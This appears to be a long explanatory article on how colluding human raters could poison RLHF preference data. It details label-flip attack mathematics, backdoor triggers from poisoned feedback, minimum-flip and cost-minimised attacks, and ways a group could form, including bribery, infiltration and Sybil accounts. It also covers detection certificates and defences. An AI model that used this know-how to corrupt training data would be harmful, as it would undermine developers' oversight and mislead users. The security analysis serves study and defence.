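# Colluding raters as an insider threat to reward models

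## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers pay or invite raters to compare two answers to the same request and record which is better. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developers then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. ChatGPT made the method famous at the end of 2022. RLHF is now one of several stages that a commercial chatbot goes through before release.

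Raters have legitimate access to this process, and their recorded choices set the standard for a good answer in training. A few of them could agree to record false choices on certain subjects to change how the finished model behaves. How much they could change it depends on what happens to each rating after they submit it.

### From a prompt to a comparison

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders and plant-breeding treaties. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on requests paired with good answers until it replies in the form of an answer.

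Next, raters compare the model's answers. Suppose, to borrow an example from Lambert, that a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow, and the model produces two answers. One bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other is warmer, calls the panic normal and suggests a single quick run-through. The rater picks the warmer one. Some interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers an answer, on a scale of up to eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. They store each comparison as a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred answer.

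The rater may also have written the prompt. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) points out that in a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers. Such a rater controls both the prompt and the choice of the better answer, but doesn't write the answers.

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which most later recipes follow, used 33,000 prompts at this stage. Developers usually need more than one round of ratings, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, and the model changes as it trains. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

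### The reward model

The second model is called a reward model. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score $r(x, y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Raters supply choices and never scores, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. They take it from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

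$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Say the reward model currently gives the warm answer 1.0 and the blunt answer 0.0. Since $e^{1}$ is about 2.718 and $e^{0}$ is 1, the warm answer has a 2.718 / 3.718 chance of being preferred, or about 73%. Scores of 5.0 and 4.0 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%.

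Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater had chosen the blunt answer, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the two scores in the opposite direction. The developers minimise the average loss over the whole data set, usually in a single pass, because further passes tend to make the model memorise its examples. In its standard form, this average doesn't account for who made a choice or why, so a false label gets the same weight as a sincere one.

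### Training against the reward model

In the last stage the raters are absent. The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often one called proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

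Here $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. In practice the developers subtract $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start loses 0.23 points.

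The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues explain that without it, the language model can drift toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably, or end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method their paper introduced, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, with the same log-loss and with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the reward model's score:

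$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Each label then acts on the language model directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning in between.

### Insiders and four kinds of bad rating

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider threat as the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, on purpose or not. The agency also counts contractors and vendors as insiders, so the definition covers raters who work for an outside supplier.

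CISA's distinction between intentional and unintentional insider harm applies well to data labelling for AI, although CISA doesn't usually have that setting in mind. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that CISA revised its guide in September 2026 and that the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive. For labelling, it helps to separate four things that can all look like a bad label in a spreadsheet.

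The mildest case is honest disagreement between raters. One rater finds a warm answer kind, while another finds it padded and prefers a blunt one. Both have done their job, so it would be hard to call either a threat. Lambert considers it an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as information.

Carelessness is different, because the rater has not really made a judgement. They might skim two long answers at the end of a shift, or click on the wrong one. CISA would class this as an unintentional threat, a category it divides into negligence and accident. The rater isn't pursuing a goal, but the errors may still be biased, for instance towards whichever answer looks longer.

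When the fee is the same whether or not they read the answers, some raters click through quickly to earn more per hour. This cheating is intentional, but they want money and don't care what the model learns from their labels.

A rater who deliberately steers a model reads both answers, knows which is better and records the other one in order to change the model. Rando and Tramèr study an attacker who wants to plant harmful behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is in the prompt, while keeping the model safe the rest of the time so that nobody notices. Such a rater has good reason to label ordinary comparisons well. A manager who ranked raters by overall accuracy might therefore put the steering rater near the top and a tired rater near the bottom.

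CISA also has a category of collusive threats, but it uses the term only for insiders who work with an outside party, such as criminals who recruit an employee to help with fraud. Colluding raters fit this category if an outsider pays for or organises the collusion, but they could equally well arrange it among themselves.

### Why a label is hard to check

Most comparisons have no right answer against which to check a suspicious label. Lambert contrasts a question about who is president, which has a right answer, with a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two chatbots each wrote such a poem, and no fact determines which is better. Even on factual prompts, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be right or both wrong.

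A preference also combines judgments about several qualities into one choice. The warm answer and the blunt one differ in length, tone and the amount of practical advice, and two raters can weigh these differently without either making a mistake. Choices can also depend on how the interface displays the options and on habits the instructions don't mention, such as a liking for long answers, neat formatting or agreement with the user's own opinions. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether people have stable preferences to measure. Theorems in social choice theory show that no method of combining many people's preferences satisfies every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

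When Rando and Tramèr trained a reward model on unaltered comparisons, it gave the higher score to the response the human chose in just under three quarters of test pairs, which they consider a very strong result for the data set. Labels that contradict the reward model are therefore common, and such a label is not in itself a reason to suspect the rater.

Some labels can be checked. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. If a prompt demands that every sentence start with the letter g, anyone can verify whether the response complies. Developers also give raters detailed written instructions, so a reviewer can catch a rater who prefers what the instructions plainly forbid. Such review is much weaker on prompts where the instructions leave room for judgement. A rater who tries to steer the model only on those prompts can defend each label as a matter of taste.

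### Where human judgement enters in 2026

Human comparisons were the only workable source of preference labels until models of the GPT-4 generation became dependable enough to judge answers, at far lower cost. Lambert (2026) reports that model-written text has largely displaced human writing in supervised fine-tuning, but that the picture for comparisons is mixed. AI labels perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, yet the leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and AI labels behind their latest models is not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are more consistent but more biased. Both kinds of comparison are used for DPO as well as for reward models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on producing preference data more efficiently, describes DPO as a widely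 used alternative to the two-step method.

Ordinary users also rate answers. Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and let the user pick the better one. Depending on the product, these ratings may train the next model or only help evaluate the current one. When they are used for training, the raters include people the developer never hired.

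Rubrics, or written grading criteria, are a newer route. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt must contain, with a weight for each item, and a language model grades answers against it. The method spread from late 2024 as a way to extend reinforcement learning to prompts without a checkable answer, for example in scientific reasoning. Language models now draft many rubrics. Where an expert writes the criteria, or the reference answer behind them, human judgement enters one step earlier than in a comparison and has a wider effect, because each criterion affects the score of every answer the model tries on that prompt.

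Much of the training in mathematics, programming and other fields where a program can test the result now uses automatically checked rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks each attempt, and training reinforces the ones that pass. Such training uses a growing share of the computing power behind leading models. It also blocks the attack a rater could mount. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that a process with rule-based rewards uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to corrupt.

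That protection covers only what rules can check. There is no automatic test for tone, helpfulness or when to refuse a request, so developers of reasoning models still train for them with preferences. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 model R1 mainly on checked answers, then finished with a round that combined those checks with reward models fitted to preferences.

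## Who the raters are and what they can touch

Developers rarely employ their raters themselves. A typical rater is a freelancer whom an outside company recruits, pays and supervises.

### From the AI company to the rater

An AI company that wants comparisons or rubrics usually buys them from a data vendor such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor. The vendor divides the order into projects, advertises for workers and gives each one an account for receiving tasks and submitting work. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, follows Katya, a former freelance journalist who came to Mercor through a recruiting firm's LinkedIn post. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera. When Mercor offered her a job some weeks later, she had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software. Her managers called the customer "the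 client" and never told her whose model she was helping to train.

The vendor Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates available, and another vendor, Mercor, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. These figures cover every kind of data work, so they don't show how many people rate answers. A single project can also involve thousands of people. Dzieza describes one for Meta with about 5,000, and Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, cites an internal document in which some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000.

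There are far fewer buyers, and they share suppliers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026), Mercor places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. A weakness in one vendor's hiring could therefore affect several competing models.

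Pay varies widely. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that data workers in Kenya often earn a few dollars a day. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a median of $15 an hour in a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Specialists can earn much more. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks vendors' job boards, showed rates for law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour at one vendor to $300 at another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys even more.

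Advertised rates overstate what people take home, because the work comes in bursts. Two thirds of the workers in the American survey spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Rates can also drop without warning. Mercor ended the Meta project, which paid $21 an hour, then invited the same people to do the same job for $16.

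### Vetting and monitoring

The two best-documented rating projects date from 2022 and vetted their raters differently. OpenAI hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI screened them. The company measured how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75%. It also graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts and asked them which topics they felt able to judge.

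Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic invited experienced American raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and kept those who wrote varied, sophisticated conversations. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and didn't filter anyone on label quality. When they later compared their own labels with the raters', the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time.

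Both methods select for ability, so someone who planned to record false labels later could pass either one by doing honest work at the start. A background check helps confirm a person's identity, but it is unlikely to reveal a plan they haven't yet acted on.

Monitoring has since become much more intrusive. Workers told Dzieza that software called Insightful timed them to the second, recorded what they did on their computers and could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive. Vendors say they need it to count hours and to stop people from using AI. Some workers switched it off, either to finish a task unpaid or to consult a chatbot unseen. Cox found that some raters on OpenAI's projects also review other raters' work and look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording. These checks target people who skip the work, so they would probably miss a rater who does it carefully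 and then lies about the result.

### What a rater controls

How much control raters have over the prompt depends on the project. Anthropic's raters wrote their own. In the InstructGPT data, raters wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, or about 20%, and the rest came from OpenAI's customers. Hundreds of people on a 2026 OpenAI project called Lily read past ChatGPT conversations, so the prompt is fixed before they see it. A rater who writes prompts can choose the subject and insert a trigger, while one who only receives them has to wait for a suitable prompt.

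The label is the only thing every rater controls, and a single decision can count many times. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Every pair in a ranking becomes a comparison, so four answers yield six comparisons and nine yield 36. A rater who reversed a ranking of nine would reverse all 36. To save money, OpenAI had only one rater label most of these comparisons, so there was no second label to check a false one against.

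Raters often write text as well as choosing labels. Those on Project Lily critique ChatGPT's answers for faults such as flattering the user, and many of the people Dzieza interviewed write rubrics or ideal answers. A well-argued rationale could make a false label look like a considered opinion, but unlike a click alone, it also gives a reviewer something to check.

Freelancers have some choice of tasks, but it is usually limited. They can turn down a project, and OpenAI told its raters to skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear. On one of Katya's projects, a manager announced new tasks in the team's chat channel, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Under that system, a fast worker gets more tasks but can't necessarily pick the topics. Vendors can narrow the choice further by assigning the work themselves.

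### What stays out of reach

Raters don't write the answers they compare. They can word a prompt to invite a certain kind of answer, but if the model produces two harmless ones, neither label will reward harm. Rando and Tramèr give this as one reason an attack through ratings should be harder than one on supervised fine-tuning, where an attacker could also supply the answer. They also assume that developers reuse the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning. If developers don't, a trigger planted in a prompt may never come up again in training.

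An ordinary rater can't change other people's labels. A reviewer may have more power, since reviewers judge their colleagues' work. A colluding group that includes a reviewer might get its labels approved more easily, but only if the vendor sends those labels to that reviewer.

Raters have no say in how the developer trains the model or which comparisons it uses. Anthropic, for example, discarded every comparison in which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference. Raters also don't normally learn the results. A rater who doesn't know which model the labels are for, or whether the developer will use them for training or only for testing, would struggle to target a particular company and could hardly tell whether an attack had worked. However, Cox's sources knew that they were working on OpenAI's models, and people on the $21 project knew that the client was Meta.

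### How a few people become a large share

A group's influence depends partly on its share of the data, which can be far larger than its share of the workforce. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 raters had produced about 80% of their data at the time they checked, an average of 4% each. The five busiest therefore produced at least 20% between them, and probably more, because people seldom work at exactly the same pace.

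Anthropic's final data set had about 162,000 comparisons. If the split stayed the same, five people would have supplied at least 32,000 of them.

Ouyang and colleagues don't say how evenly their roughly 40 raters shared the work. If they had split it equally, each would have done 2.5% of it, and any five would have done 12.5%. With an uneven split, the busiest five would have done more. OpenAI kept the team small so that it could stay in close contact with raters who did the job full time.

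| Project | Raters counted | Their share of the data | Average per rater | Minimum for the five busiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | about 20 | about 80% | 4% | 20% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 40 | 100% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Illustrative project of 10,000 people | 10,000 | 100% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The last row shows how much the size of a project matters. If 10,000 people share the work evenly, a group would need 500 members to supply 5% of the labels, a share that five of Anthropic's raters could easily have exceeded. But the work on large projects may not be spread evenly, especially when people compete for tasks. A small group can also matter within one subject. If only 50 people on such a project were qualified to rate legal answers, five of them would supply about 10% of the legal labels. Companies don't publish how many labels each person supplies for current models,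 so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to current practice.

### How a group could form

Collusion is simplest among raters who already know each other, and many do or could. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran chat channels for their raters in 2022, and vendors do the same today, with hundreds or thousands of people in a channel. Raters also recruit friends and colleagues. One screenwriter in Dzieza's article found Mercor through a link another screenwriter had posted in their union members' Facebook group. Such contacts are normal in any workplace, and raters use them mostly to ask for advice or more work. When Mercor moved the Meta project to the lower rate, it closed most of the chat channels and blocked direct messages. Those changes would make collusion harder, but they also make it harder for raters to discuss a pay cut.

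An outsider could instead bribe existing raters. The median worker in the American survey had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Doubling that income for five people for a year would cost about $113,000, which a government or a large company could easily afford. Finding the right five would be harder, because confidentiality agreements forbid raters to say what they work on. Any rater approached might also report the offer.

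Infiltration, in which members of the group apply for the job themselves, avoids that risk. They would have to pass the usual vetting, but vendors hire in large numbers and sometimes in a hurry. Mercor once emailed Katya a job offer at half past six on a Sunday evening, with the introductory call 45 minutes later. The applicants might not end up on the same project, and they might not stay on it, because vendors cancel projects abruptly and drop people who work too slowly.

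A person who has passed the checks could also share or sell their account, leaving the vendor paying someone it has never interviewed. One person or organisation could run several such accounts, known as Sybil accounts, that each look like an independent rater. Producing enough plausible writing for all of them used to take a lot of labour, but language models have made it easy. Background checks and on-camera interviews still make each extra identity hard to establish, and reviewers look for AI-written text. Ordinary users who rate answers inside a chatbot go through no hiring process.

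### Why anyone would do it

The most obvious motive is money, either as a bribe or as a gain from the changed model. A company might want a chatbot to recommend its products, or a rival might want the model to get worse. Political motives are just as plausible. A government or movement could try to change how a widely used model describes a war, a party or a minority, and its supporters might do the work for free. High pay does little to protect against political motives, so a lawyer earning $400 an hour isn't necessarily a safer choice than a generalist earning $15.

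Raters also have real grievances, and some might see a false label as a form of protest. In the survey by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. In addition, 74% worried that AI would help spread disinformation, and 54% worried about surveillance.

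There is little sign that many raters secretly alter labels. Worries about pay and working conditions have mostly led them to organise openly. Koebler reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya campaigns for better pay, mental health services and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its members have put their names to public complaints. Low pay makes raters cheaper for an outsider to bribe, but it doesn't mean they are likely to accept.

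### Incidents on record

Most known misconduct among raters is cheating to save effort. In September 2026 Cox reported that several people hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of them shared a termination letter citing doubts about the "authenticity" of their work, and said they had just needed a boost. Another said managers dismissed people for this all the time. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it immediately removes anyone it catches. Dzieza found similar behaviour under time pressure. One retail expert, whose target time for a task had fallen from eight hours to three and a half, turned off the monitoring software, asked chatbots for help and had another chatbot make the result sound more human.

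One rater in Cox's article, who had worked on models for various AI companies, described choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer in order to sabotage the training. This is a rare first-hand account of intentional false labelling. The rater wasn't sure it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

Two better-known cases of tampering involved insiders with technical access. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. The company said its commercial products were unaffected and that press reports had exaggerated the losses. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the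 standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and said whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process.

The Grok change took effect at once, users noticed it within hours, and xAI could undo it by restoring the old text. A change made through ratings would be slower and less certain, because it would have to survive training, and harder to reverse once it was part of the model.

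None of these incidents shows raters colluding to steer a model, and there doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case. It may not have happened, or it may have happened without anyone noticing. Companies also have little reason to publicise such a discovery, and raters' contracts forbid them to discuss their work in any detail.

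## How flipped labels move a reward model

No case has been documented, so researchers have used the mathematics of training and experiments in which they flip labels themselves to estimate what a few raters could achieve. The mathematics is clearest for a linear reward model, which represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features. It scores the answer by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results.

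### The effect of one flip

Write $\psi(x,y)$ for an answer's features and $\theta$ for the weights, so that the score is $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)$. For one comparison, let $d=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$ be the preferred answer's features minus the other's. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(\theta\cdot d)$. Training repeatedly calculates the gradient of the loss, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. For an honest label the gradient is

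$$g=-\sigma(-\theta\cdot d)\,d.$$

A label flip swaps the two answers. That turns $d$ into $-d$, and the gradient becomes

$$g_{\text{flip}}=\sigma(\theta\cdot d)\,d.$$

The difference between the two is

$$g_{\text{flip}}-g=\big[\sigma(\theta\cdot d)+\sigma(-\theta\cdot d)\big]\,d=d,$$

because the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 1. The weights have dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector at the first step of training and at the last. Since training moves against the gradient, the flip pushes the weights away from whatever distinguished the better answer. The push is strong when the two answers differ a lot, and it vanishes when their features are identical.

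*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the same result for DPO when the language model is log-linear, meaning the probability of an answer is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the normalising constants cancel, and a flip shifts the gradient by $\beta d$. The size of this shift does not depend on the label or the weights, so a developer can calculate it for every comparison before training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same researchers, builds a defence on this fact.

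### Three comparisons and two features

Suppose a reward model has only two features, warmth and practical advice, and three comparisons to learn from.

| Comparison | Answer the honest rater prefers | $d$ (warmth, advice) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warmer, with the same amount of advice | (1, 0) |
| 2 | More advice, equally warm | (0, 1) |
| 3 | Warmer, but with less advice | (1, −1) |

Training starts with both weights at zero, so every $\sigma$ is 0.5. With honest labels, the gradients add up to −0.5 × (2, 0) = (−1, 0), so the first step raises the weight on warmth and leaves the weight on advice unchanged. If the rater flips comparison 3, the total becomes −0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, −1), and the first step raises the weight on advice instead. The flip shifts the gradient by (1, −1), which is the $d$ of comparison 3.

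When the weights are 1 for warmth and 0 for advice, the gradient is (−0.54, −0.23) with honest labels and (0.46, −1.23) with the flip. Both have changed since the start, but the gap between them is still (1, −1).

Adding a standard penalty of half the sum of the squared weights keeps the weights from growing forever on so little data. With honest labels, training then ends with weights of 0.69 for warmth and 0.11 for advice. The flip swaps them, to 0.11 for warmth and 0.69 for advice. For the answers in comparison 3, the model trained on honest labels gives the warmer one a 64% chance of being preferred, and the altered model gives it 36%.

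One flip in three is a very high poisoning rate, but the same flip could reverse both weights at a much lower one. Suppose the data set also held 997 comparisons between answers that differ only in a third feature, spelling. Their gradients are zero for warmth and advice, so the single flip would still reverse those two weights, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Features overlap in real data sets, but a group's share of the comparisons that bear on its goal still matters more than its share of the whole data set.

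### How many flips a change needs

Yang and colleagues start from the model an attacker wants and work backwards to the flips. Let $\theta^\dagger$ be the target weights, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss at those weights. Training stops where the gradient is zero, and at the target it isn't, so the flips have to cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta d_i=-g^\dagger,$$

where $F$ is the set of flipped comparisons. In the example $\beta$ is 1 and $g^\dagger$ is (−1, 1), which the flip of comparison 3 cancels exactly.

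As Yang and colleagues note, this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. With a single feature, it becomes the subset-sum problem of picking numbers from a list that add up to an exact total. The attacker cannot reach some targets, whichever labels they flip.

This hardness gives a developer little protection, because an attacker can settle for getting close to the target. If the flips leave a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ at the target, training ends within $\varepsilon/m$ of it, where $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The researchers also tried approximate methods on a public data set, Stanford Human Preferences. They built a target by flipping seven of 50 comparisons, and the methods recovered all seven flips in under a second. Because the researchers knew this target was reachable, the test doesn't show how often an attacker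 could reach a target of their own choosing.

There is also a simple minimum. Yang and colleagues scale the features so that each answer's feature vector has length at most 1. Two such vectors differ by at most 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, and

$$|F|\ge\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}.$$

An attacker who accepts a remaining gradient of $\varepsilon$ can subtract $\varepsilon$ from the numerator. In the example, the bound is 1.41 / 2 = 0.71, so the attacker must flip at least one label, and one is enough.

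The gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling a data set without changing its mix doubles the data's part of $g^\dagger$ and raises the bound. Collecting more of the same data therefore forces an attacker to flip more labels but doesn't much change the share they need to flip. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the effect of honest labels as well as flipped ones, so it isn't a simple remedy either.

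Two further results let a developer rule out an attack with a given number of flips, $K$. No set of $K$ flips can succeed if either of these conditions holds:

$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon>\sqrt{K}\,\lVert V\rVert,\qquad \big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon\big)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Here $V$ is the matrix of all possible shifts, and $\lVert V\rVert$ is its spectral norm, which is large when many shifts line up. $B$ is the length of the longest shift. The coherence $\mu$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how close the two most similar shifts are to lying on the same line.

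Varied comparisons are harder to exploit because their shifts are less coherent, meaning that they partly cancel or point in unrelated directions. Coherence was 0.807 in a random subset of 401 comparisons from the Stanford data and 0.263 in a subset of the same size that Yang and colleagues chose for variety. If every shift had length 1, the second condition would rule out a ten-flip attack on any target whose gradient was longer than 9.1 in the random subset or 5.8 in the varied one.

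Each certificate covers a single target, so a developer has to guess what an attacker wants. It also requires the gradient on honest labels, which a developer who suspects tampering doesn't have. An attack may still be impossible even if neither condition holds.

### The cheapest way to the same model

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) start with an attack plan that already works and ask how few label changes would produce the same reward model. Their attacker is a rater who can set labels but can't alter prompts or answers. The reward model is a language model with a linear layer on top, and in the main analysis only that layer is trained.

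Raters can save flips only when a smaller set of flips has the same effect as a larger one. The fitted weights depend on the labels only through the total shift in the gradient, so two sets of flips with the same total give the same model. In the example, suppose a fourth comparison had a $d$ of (0, −1). Flipping comparisons 1 and 4 would shift the gradient by (1, −1), and so would flipping comparison 3 alone.

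To put limits on the saving, let $\delta$ list the planned change in each comparison's label probability, with a full flip counting as 1. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of $\delta$ that affects the fitted weights. Kusaka and colleagues prove that the minimum cost is at least

$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\delta\rVert_\infty},$$

the sum of the squared entries of $P\delta$ divided by its largest entry. The minimum never exceeds the cost of the original plan. It is also no more than $\lVert P\delta\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute entries, provided that adding $P\delta$ to the honest probabilities keeps them all between 0 and 1.

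$P\delta$ can vary in only as many directions as there are features. When comparisons greatly outnumber features, most of a scattered set of flips has no effect on the model, and the attacker can drop that part. In tests on artificial data, the attacker needed fewer flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Adding features to a fixed set of comparisons cannot lower the minimum number of flips.

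The researchers then tested the new method on real data sets, starting from a published attack that flips 5% of labels to make a chatbot's answers longer. On Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, the method needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, depending on the language model. The largest reduction was from about 8,000 flips to 5,600. On a safety data set of 73,907 comparisons, it needed 8% to 13% fewer. On a third data set, which had only 3,820 comparisons and more features than comparisons, it did not reduce the number of flips.

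Flipping fewer labels also weakened the attack. On Anthropic's data, the original attack made the answers of the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, 55% longer on average, and the version with fewer flips made them 27% longer. One reason for such losses is that an attacker in the theory can choose any probability between 0 and 1, while a single label must be 0 or 1. Another is that the researchers trained the whole language model in these tests, so the features changed during training. In theory, such changes could let an attack work with far fewer flips even than this, but only if training found the right one of several equally good solutions.

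Even the largest reduction in flips leaves a poisoning rate of about 3.5%. The attack probably needs thousands of flips because making answers longer is a broad goal that affects almost every comparison.

### Promoting and demoting one answer

A narrower goal can require far fewer flipped labels. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who want to promote one chosen outcome, so that the reward model scores it at least as high as the alternatives, or demote it, so that the model scores it below them. The targets were chosen to be difficult. Attackers had to promote the outcome that an honestly trained model scored lowest, or demote the one it scored highest.

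They ran the attacks in four domains: language-model safety, simulated robot movement, Atari video games, and product recommendation based on Amazon reviews. In the safety domain, the reward model learned to judge which of two answers was less harmful from about 30,000 pairs.

| Domain | Labels flipped | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product recommendation | 1% | 60–70% |
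| Product recommendation | 5% | 100% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots (Reacher, Walker) | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% |

The language-model result amounts to roughly 90 flips, and demotion worked equally well. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the data set's limited range of prompts and answers. The same answer appears in many comparisons, so the attacker can flip a cluster of labels that all affect the target. Yang and colleagues' certificates are consistent with this explanation, since shifts that line up are easier to exploit. A data set with few repeated answers might be much harder to attack. The experiment was so expensive that the researchers ran it only once, whereas they ran the others five times.

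In the other domains, success depended heavily on the task and the attacker's goal. Demoting the best outcome for the Hopper robot worked almost every time with 1% of labels flipped, but promoting the worst one was unreliable even at 5%. No attack method was best in every case.

In most of these tests, the attacker could see the whole data set, including every label, but couldn't change the outcomes and didn't know the random numbers that training started from. Knowing the reward model's design mattered little. On the simulated robots, attackers who didn't know the design did about as well as those who did. On the Atari games, a simple method that needed no information about the model roughly matched the more elaborate ones.

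The attacks were also hard to notice. Test accuracy barely fell in the language-model case, because the flips were so few and concentrated. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than 10 points needn't make a preference data set look suspicious, since people disagree so often. None of the standard defences they tried made much difference in the language-model case.

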